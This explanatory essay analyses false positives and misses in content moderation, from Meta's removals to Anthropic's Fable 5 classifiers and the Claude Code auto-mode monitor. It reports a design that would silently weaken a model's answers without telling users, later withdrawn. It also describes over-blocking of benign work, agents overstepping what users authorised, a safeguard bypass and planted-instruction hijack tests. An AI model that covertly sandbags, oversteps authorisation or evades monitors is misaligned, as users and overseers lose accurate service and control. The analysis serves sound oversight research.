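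TikTok has the opposite problem. Only 2.4% of its removals were wrong, but if 96% of the items were violations, there were few harmless ones to remove by mistake. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items removed, would then be at least 40%, even allowing for rounding.

Comparing the platforms by their false discovery rates is risky, and breaking the rates down by language would often be impossible. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead. Even the number of removals is uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the EU database contains about 170,000. Dividing successful appeals by removals would give very different rates depending on which count is used.

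### Meta raises its threshold

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and that one to two out of every ten removals might have been wrong. Meta's own estimate therefore amounts to a false discovery rate of 10% to 20%, which implies hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals a day.

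Meta then set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove content. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user to report a post instead of searching for such posts automatically. It also relaxed some of its rules, including those on immigration and gender. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the result as a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts.

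In May 2025 Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This does not by itself show that the tools became more accurate, because the number would also have halved if Meta had removed half as much content with the same share of errors. Some of the rules also changed between the two quarters, which makes them harder to compare.

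Meta also publishes estimates of how often people see content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Most other categories barely changed. Meta called both increases small and attributed the first partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Both are small as a share of all views, but the first is a relative increase of about 30% to 50%. Unlike appeals, these estimates can reveal rule-breaking content that moderation missed, because they come from samples of what people view, but they only count content that broke the rules in force at the time.

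Facebook's EU report for late 2025 gives a false discovery rate of 4% and a miss rate of 48%. The 4% is well below Kaplan's estimate of 10% to 20%, and this may be a real improvement, since a higher threshold should reduce wrong removals. But Kaplan's estimate covered Meta's removals in general, while the 4% covers automated tools, and the two may have been calculated differently.

The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Meta set up and funds to review some of its moderation decisions, criticised the changes in April 2025. It wrote that Meta had announced them hastily and published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. On the same day it overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts supporting the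 anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024. Meta said it would comply with the rulings on individual posts, which are binding, unlike the Board's wider recommendations.

This episode partly fits the claim that complaints push toolmakers to define false positives in a way that suits the people who receive the flags. After users and politicians complained about removals, Meta both raised its threshold and narrowed its rules. When it raised the threshold, Meta openly accepted more misses but kept its definition of a mistake. The narrower rules changed that definition, so removing some posts would have been correct in December but a mistake in January. But the pressure was partly political and came from people who objected to being moderated, so this was not alert fatigue. Users who want harmful posts removed also complain, and they can use the EU's appeals to press for removal.

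### Whose rule a reversal applies

A platform can judge a removal by its own rules or by the law, and the person who appeals may use a third standard. Article 20 requires the platform to restore a post only if it breaks neither the law nor the platform's terms, so a user who shows that her post was legal can still lose the appeal.

In practice, the company's rules matter most. TikTok and Snapchat told the EU that whenever they remove content on their own initiative, they do so under their terms of service. X said it takes no such action on the grounds that content is illegal. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, which it interprets with reference to human rights, and does not accept disputes about illegal content. It is independent of the platforms, but it mainly applies rules that they wrote and can change.

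The Czech photographer won because the nipples in the picture were blurred. Without the blurring, the removal would probably have counted as correct under Meta's rules, even if the picture had been just as lawful and the photographer just as sure that Facebook was wrong.

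## Claude Fable 5: a company, its users and a government move the line

Meta can turn a correct removal into a mistake by rewriting its rules, and Anthropic has the same power over the flags on its AI models. It used that power several times between June and September 2026, while customers pushed for fewer flags and the US government pushed for more. The flags came from the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved organisations.

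### From written rules to a fallback

Anthropic builds a classifier from a constitution, its name for a written set of rules on what the classifier should catch and what it should let through. It then produces training examples that follow the rules and trains the classifier on them. For security, the company also collected harmful exchanges and added attacks that its automated testers had generated, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

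A classifier can block a harmless request because the rule is too broad or because it misapplies a good rule. The user sees the same notice in both cases. By the company's standard, only the second is an error, and a better classifier would fix it. If the rule is too broad, better training makes the classifier block the harmless request more reliably.

Security requests go through two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads Fable 5's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which combines the probe's result with its own assessment and decides whether to block the request.

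What happens to a flagged request depends on how the person reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user gets a notice. A developer who has built Fable 5 into a product gets a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A flag that slightly weakens an answer in the app can therefore break a developer's product. In Anthropic's own tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well models operate a computer, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where the safeguards stepped in.

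### What the 0.05% figure measures

Anthropic's researchers had tested this kind of system in two papers. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they ran classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from the company's chat service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), they ran a two-stage system on live traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow test, so the system's verdicts did not affect the answers. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

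Both figures count refusals, whether right or wrong. They still limit how high the false positive rate can be. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

share refused = b × d + (1 − b) × f, so f can be at most (share refused) / (1 − b)

Since nearly all queries are harmless, b is close to zero, and a system that refuses 0.05% of queries wrongly refuses at most about one harmless query in 2,000. But its false discovery rate could be almost anything. Out of a million queries, the system would refuse 500. Assuming it refused every harmful query, 80% of its refusals would be mistakes if 100 of the million were harmful, and 10% would be mistakes if 450 were.

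Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of queries describes an older model, so it isn't a false positive rate for Fable 5, whose classifiers cover more topics. The figure also counts queries, whereas the "less than 5%" that Anthropic announced for Fable 5 counts sessions. If a system flags 0.05% of queries at random, about 5% of 100-query sessions will contain a flag.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

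A classifier can only estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, and attackers disguise their requests. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it therefore blocks some requests "that we know are likely benign". These requests form the safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to fall outside it. The margin also limits the harm from small bypasses, because a trick that gets past the classifier may only reach something in the margin that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

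Some simple arithmetic, which is not Anthropic's, shows why a company might do this. Suppose it considers one missed harmful request m times as bad as one needless block. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it makes sense to the company when

p × m > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (m + 1)

If m is 1,000, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it receives 10,000 requests that each have a 0.2% chance, blocking all of them stops about 20 harmful requests and about 9,980 harmless ones. The company intended every one of those blocks, so none is a mistake by its own standard, but every blocked harmless request is a mistake by the users' standard.

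The company and its users can both be right about the facts, since the company knows the odds for the whole group and each user knows what she wanted. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, whose answer is much better than no answer, so each needless block does less harm. This raises m and gives the company reason to block even more.

The four categories in Anthropic's July list of security requests differ in what the company intends to block:

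| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find | Block until it can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
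| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow; any blocks are likely to be false positives |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Defenders also routinely use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Anthropic acknowledges this but says the techniques are too dangerous to allow.

Whether a search for vulnerabilities is high-risk or low-risk depends partly on what other companies' models can do. When a competitor releases a better model, more vulnerabilities become easy to find elsewhere, and blocks that were correct become ones Anthropic would rather avoid, even though the requests and the classifier haven't changed.

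### The launch, and a safeguard that users could not see

Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average, but Anthropic said at launch that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Opus 4.8. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, its models beat specialised software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without having been trained for the task. Gene therapy needs this skill, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

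Blocked biologists lost a lot by Anthropic's own account, since the company said Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its in-house drug design about tenfold. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. Anthropic's example is captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company knew biologists would be frustrated, but said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

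In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended this choice. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without the safeguards, so the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. He still wanted the company to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%. His argument is a fair answer to a biologist who used the app, since she could do everything in June that she could do in May, but it depends on users knowing when they are getting the weaker model.

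The original system card said that when a request concerned frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced language models, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and on 10 June the company gave in. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The company said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and developers would get a reason.

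Nobody can dispute a flag they don't know about. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model or her own instructions, and only Anthropic could have counted the false positives. Independent testers also couldn't have told whether a low score on an AI research task came from the model or the safeguard.

The change made these flags visible but didn't reduce them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wrote that dropping this category of refusals entirely would be much better. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing Anthropic's rule, so that the lab with the best model would stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it.

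Anthropic's stated reason was that it might otherwise speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack similar safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. It also said the classifiers narrowly targeted tasks such as building systems for large-scale training and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But safety researchers who train large models to study them may need the same systems, and a classifier might be unable to distinguish their requests from a competitor's.

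Visible fallbacks solved only part of the testers' problem. Fable 5's classifiers fired so consistently on security tests that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so an independent tester would mostly have measured the older model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but evaluators without that kind of access could not check the company's claims about what the model could do.

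### The government objects to a miss

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. The order required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

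Anthropic later argued that the bypass had only reached the safety margin, meaning that the classifiers had missed something Anthropic blocks only as a precaution. The less capable models it tested, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. Its comparison is still relevant, because an attacker gains little from a model that does only what other available models can do. But a government that first hears of a bypass can't know how much it allows, and Anthropic says that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

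Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft grades a bypass on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could learn of it. If a bypass takes attackers no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and it counts as "informational". The June bypass would probably get that grade if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The draft sets out which misses matter, as the July list does for false positives.

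The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so even by its own standard, programmers got more false positives because of a bypass that it says involved only routine defensive work.

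This is evidence against the claim that alert fatigue decides where toolmakers draw the line. The people who received the flags wanted fewer, but Anthropic gave them more under pressure from a government worried about misses.

### August: 85% fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still could not be used for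 professional biology research or drug development.

The drop reflects changes in both what the classifier was meant to block and how accurately it did so. In June, Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology questions, so a flag on a student's question about cells was intentional, but in August the same flag would have been a mistake. Anthropic also says the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests, but the 85% figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from that improvement.

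In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, instead says that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

Suppose there had been 1,000 biology fallbacks, 200 of them on professional research that Anthropic still blocks. If the other 800 fell by 85% to 120, the total would be 320, a drop of only 68%. For both descriptions to be roughly right, professional research must have caused very few of the fallbacks. That is possible, since far more people ask about their health than design molecules. But then the 85% figure would barely reflect the experience of professional biologists.

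### September: fewer interventions under a new rule

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security safeguards. It also said in the announcement that the safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Interventions include correct blocks, so the two statements are equivalent only if correct blocks also fell by 60% or were too rare to matter.

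Anthropic also says that part of the drop came from a new rule. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times. Let v be the number of the original 100 that concerned work the new rule allows, and assume that all of these have disappeared. Then the other interventions fell by (60 − v) / (100 − v):

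| Interventions that the new rule removed (v) | Fall in all other interventions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 0% |

The announcement does not give v, so readers can't tell how much more accurate the classifier has become. It probably improved somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new classifier blocks significantly less defensive coding, such as patching known vulnerabilities, which the company never intended to block.

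To measure this, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. That model applied Anthropic's policy, and the programmers whose work it judged had no say. Users of the older models may also ask for different things than Fable 5.1's users do. The system card reports near-zero rates of over-refusal, but Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers, so they don't measure the classifiers' false positives.

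The trouble in June began when Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, after which the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks. Two months after it returned, Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5's successor to look for vulnerabilities. The company still blocks exploit writing. It also blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form of software that computers run, because attackers often lack the source code.

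Anthropic has a good argument for allowing the rest. Defenders need to find their vulnerabilities before they can fix them, and other models could already find many. But this was also true in June. Fable 5.1 is meant to allow some searches that Fable 5 was meant to block in July, so a flag on them that was correct then is now a false positive.

Customers had some influence on this. Anthropic presented the September changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to their feedback. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Routing companies direct requests to different AI models, so he may benefit when customers look beyond Claude. Axios does not report how many of his users wanted this.

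Anthropic had also promised at launch to narrow its safeguards, so it might have made the same changes without the complaints. It didn't give customers everything they wanted. It kept blocking penetration testing, and chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at security work. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. This only partly fits the claim about alert fatigue, because Anthropic changed the definition of a mistake in customers' favour only where it thought the risk was low.

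### What Anthropic has published about misses

The drops in flags mean little without miss rates from before and after. Anthropic has published some evidence on misses for most of these changes, but it comes from different tests:

| Change | Effect on flags | Evidence on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, launch | Under 5% of sessions | Flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a test of exploit writing |
| 1 July, new security classifier | More flags on harmless coding, no figure | Blocked one technique in over 99% of cases |
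| 7 August, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers on harmful content, no figure |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer security interventions | Flagged virtually all harmful examples in Anthropic's own test |

The launch figure implies a miss rate of 0.7%, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the safeguards. The classifiers also took an average of 27 turns to raise a flag, where a turn is one step of the model's work. Because the September score was nearly 100%, that test can't detect a small decline, especially on requests less obvious than those it included.

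Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked and go back to try something else, and found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. This is better evidence that the September change did not increase misses. But the attacker was pursuing clearly harmful goals such as ransomware, so the test couldn't show whether people are now using the permitted vulnerability searches to prepare attacks.

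Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had used a series of requests that Anthropic's policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, and a weaker model had supplied the critical steps in each.

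Fable 5.1 missed nothing in those four sessions if each request is judged separately, but judged by the outcome, it helped produce four exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done something similar on their own, which would make the help unimportant. Even so, the company's rule determined whether these cases counted as misses, just as it determines which blocks count as false positives.

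The evidence is weakest for biology, where flags dropped the most and where Anthropic says misuse could be catastrophic. The company could run the June and August classifiers on the same set of harmful requests and publish both miss rates. It may be reluctant to publish them, since attackers could use them to estimate how often they would succeed, but it could give the results to a government tester instead.

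### The same request from a different person

Anthropic wrote in July that legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A classifier can't verify either from the request. Verified-access programmes check users in advance, so the company can allow a request from one user and block the same request from another.

Take again the company that blocks anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A request for help with a penetration test might have a 0.2% chance if it comes from an unknown user and a 0.01% chance if it comes from a security firm the company has vetted. Under the same rule, the company then blocks the unknown user's request and helps the firm.

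Anthropic was already doing this in 2025. It exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept their information secure. It now has two formal programmes:

- The Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic said that the programme would soon include Mythos models.
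- The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the security safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

These programmes help only the people they admit. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a penetration tester in another country had to use a weaker model, even if she had a sound contract. Vetting also produces false positives when it turns away honest applicants, and the classifier's statistics don't include them.

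The programmes can make Fable's figures look better without any change to its classifiers. The biologists and security professionals whom Fable blocks most often are also the most likely to apply. Once they move to Mythos, their blocked requests disappear from Fable's traffic, so the share of sessions with an intervention falls. It also falls when people give up and switch to a competitor.

Anthropic has also tried to help defenders without giving them the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a finished product, such as a patch or a security alert, has much less opportunity for misuse. This approach gets patches to people who would not pass the vetting, but it does not help a tester who needs to show a client that an attack works.

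OpenAI has a similar system. It gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI also runs a programme for biologists, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. The programme is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, so the standard safeguards still apply to biologists who work alone.

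## Coding agents: approval prompts and monitors of what the model does

Fable 5's classifiers look for dangerous requests and answers, but a harmless request can lead to a harmful action. A coding agent is an AI model that repeatedly proposes a command or file change, has software on the user's computer carry it out, and reads the result before proposing the next step. An agent told to tidy up a project may delete a colleague's work, so the check has to cover what the agent does.

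### Asking the user first

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user by default to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each prompt is a flag, and the user judges it by approving or denying the action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of approval prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. If an approval means the prompt was unnecessary, the false discovery rate was 93% to 97%. Many users avoided the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

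People can approve a command without reading it. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. If approvals decided which flags were false positives, correct flags on the command would count as false positives for the other 910 testers, who approved it.

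Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is more direct evidence of alert fatigue than the studies of security analysts, but it is not conclusive. The announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random, and testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Users of Claude Code do object when they consider a decision important, rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes compared with 3% of its permission prompts.

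Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a tool that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging auto mode also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless actions.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without this check, because users can review the edits in the project's version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

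The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, it can lack relevant facts, such as who owns what the agent proposes to delete. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions. That version had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

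The classifier works in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking".
2. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Claude Code's monitor checks an action against more than 20 rules about what to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Most false positives therefore lead to only one retry, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them than it could if each one stopped the work.

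### 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 dangerous ones

Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which were calculated from the sample sizes and are not Anthropic's own figures.

| Error measured | Actions tested | After stage one | After both stages | Range for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on employees' real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
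| Misses on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Misses on artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, so one different verdict would change the rate by about two percentage points. No whole number of actions out of 52 gives 6.6% (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so that figure may be an average over several runs.

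The ranges account only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The tester study suggests there could be many of these. If they are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

The 0.4% figure is more precise, but it is less clear how the actions were labeled. Anthropic defines the figure as the share of benign actions that the classifier blocked. The company describes the sample only as its employees' real actions and does not say who judged them benign. If Anthropic assumed that all 10,000 were harmless, some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct.

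The second stage cuts the false positive rate by 8.1 points and raises the miss rate by 10.4 points. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, then for every million reviewed, the second stage prevents about 81,000 mistaken blocks and lets through 104 more dangerous actions. This is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken block. If one in 100 actions is dangerous, a miss must be less than about 77 times as bad. Anthropic does not report how common dangerous actions are. It says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

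In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### One deleted branch, three verdicts

Programmers keep separate lines of work in branches, some on their own computers and some on a shared server. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected the ones matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction "underspecified" when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated, and here the user did not specify which branches to clean up.

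Anthropic says that auto mode would block the deletion. Whether the block is a false positive depends on the standard:

- **What the user would have approved.** If she wanted the branches on the server gone, the block was a mistake. Anthropic's set of 52 actions partly uses this standard, since some are there because an employee denied them.
- **What the user authorised.** Anthropic tells the classifier that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. She never mentioned the server, so the block was correct even if she would have been happy with the deletion.
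- **What could cause harm.** If the main version of the project already includes all the work in those branches, deleting them loses nothing and the block was unnecessary. If one holds the only copy of a colleague's work, the block prevented a loss.

Changing the details changes which standards agree:

| The blocked deletion | By what she would have approved | By what she authorised | By possible harm |
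|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request; the branches are hers and their work is saved elsewhere | False positive | Correct | False positive |
| Vague request; one branch holds a colleague's only copy, and she would have approved without reading | False positive | Correct | Correct |
| She named the branch; it holds the only copy of her own work | False positive | False positive | Correct |

Anthropic designed auto mode never to allow certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to outside destinations, even when the user asks for them. A user who wants to publish her own code this way has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She may call the block a false positive, but it is correct under Anthropic's rule.

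Customers can also change what counts as a false positive. By default, the classifier treats only the current project and the servers linked to it as trusted. Anthropic lets organisations list other places they trust, so that the classifier "stops blocking routine internal operations". Blocking an upload to another of the company's projects is correct by default, but becomes a false positive once an administrator lists that project.

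### Outside tests with different standards

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April, judging its decisions by whether the request authorised each action. They wrote 128 requests for tasks such as deleting branches and cancelling computing jobs, many of them deliberately vague. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised, based on details such as the owner and ticket number. Claude Opus, an AI model, then applied the rule to the 253 actions the agent attempted. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44.

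Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). For branches alone, it let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions and blocked two of ten authorised ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets close together.

The miss rate and false positive rate also depend on which actions are counted. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Excluding those edits lowers the miss rate to 70% and raises the false positive rate to 32%. These rates describe the classifier itself, while the rates for all 253 changes describe what a user of auto mode would experience.

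The false positive rate was 9% for tasks involving low-risk targets and 35% for those involving high-risk ones, such as live services. Part of this gap may come from the choice of standard. Anthropic's default rules require the classifier to block some changes to live or shared systems because they could do damage, but the test counts a block as a false positive whenever the user authorised the action.

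A tool built to one standard can perform poorly when judged by another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 operations, such as issuing a refund, each in two situations where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. Three experts labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted cases in the test portion but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. A refund is not harmful content, so these were misses only by the standard of authorisation. Two other models, using the authorisation rules, judged all 160 cases correctly.

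Jing and colleagues also found blocks that did not reflect any verdict. One model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them stopped only because the software could not read the model's answer. The same fault affected permitted operations, and only ten of 80 went ahead. After the researchers enforced a readable format, 71 went ahead.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) judged actions by their effects. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that also destroys a protected file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin was a false positive. With an OpenAI model as its classifier, auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins, while 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

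A classifier that reads only the request and the command cannot distinguish a dangerous task from its harmless twin. Wu and colleagues had the same OpenAI model judge commands under their own instructions, with access to the full conversation. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. They then ran each command in an isolated environment where they could undo it, and showed the model what had changed. With this added evidence and the same definition of a mistake, false positives fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%.

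### After auto mode became the default

In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. Current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The August announcement includes new evidence on how often the classifier misses attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards, tried 720 times to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and no attempt succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode.

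The announcement includes no new false positive rate, and the 0.4% from March describes an older version of the classifier. The closest figure comes from a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure does not show how many of the blocks were correct. If the false positive rate were still 0.4% and errors were independent, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so mistakes alone could account for Gusto's figure.

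Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model score how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

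Approval fatigue was one of Anthropic's main reasons for building auto mode. Anthropic replaced users as the judge of actions and gave the new judge a stricter rule than most users were applying. If it had instead counted every prompt that users approved as a false positive, nearly all prompts would have been false positives, and the obvious remedy would have been to stop asking. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interruptions, and published both rates. This is evidence that alert fatigue can change who judges an action without making the alert recipient's wishes the standard.

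### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

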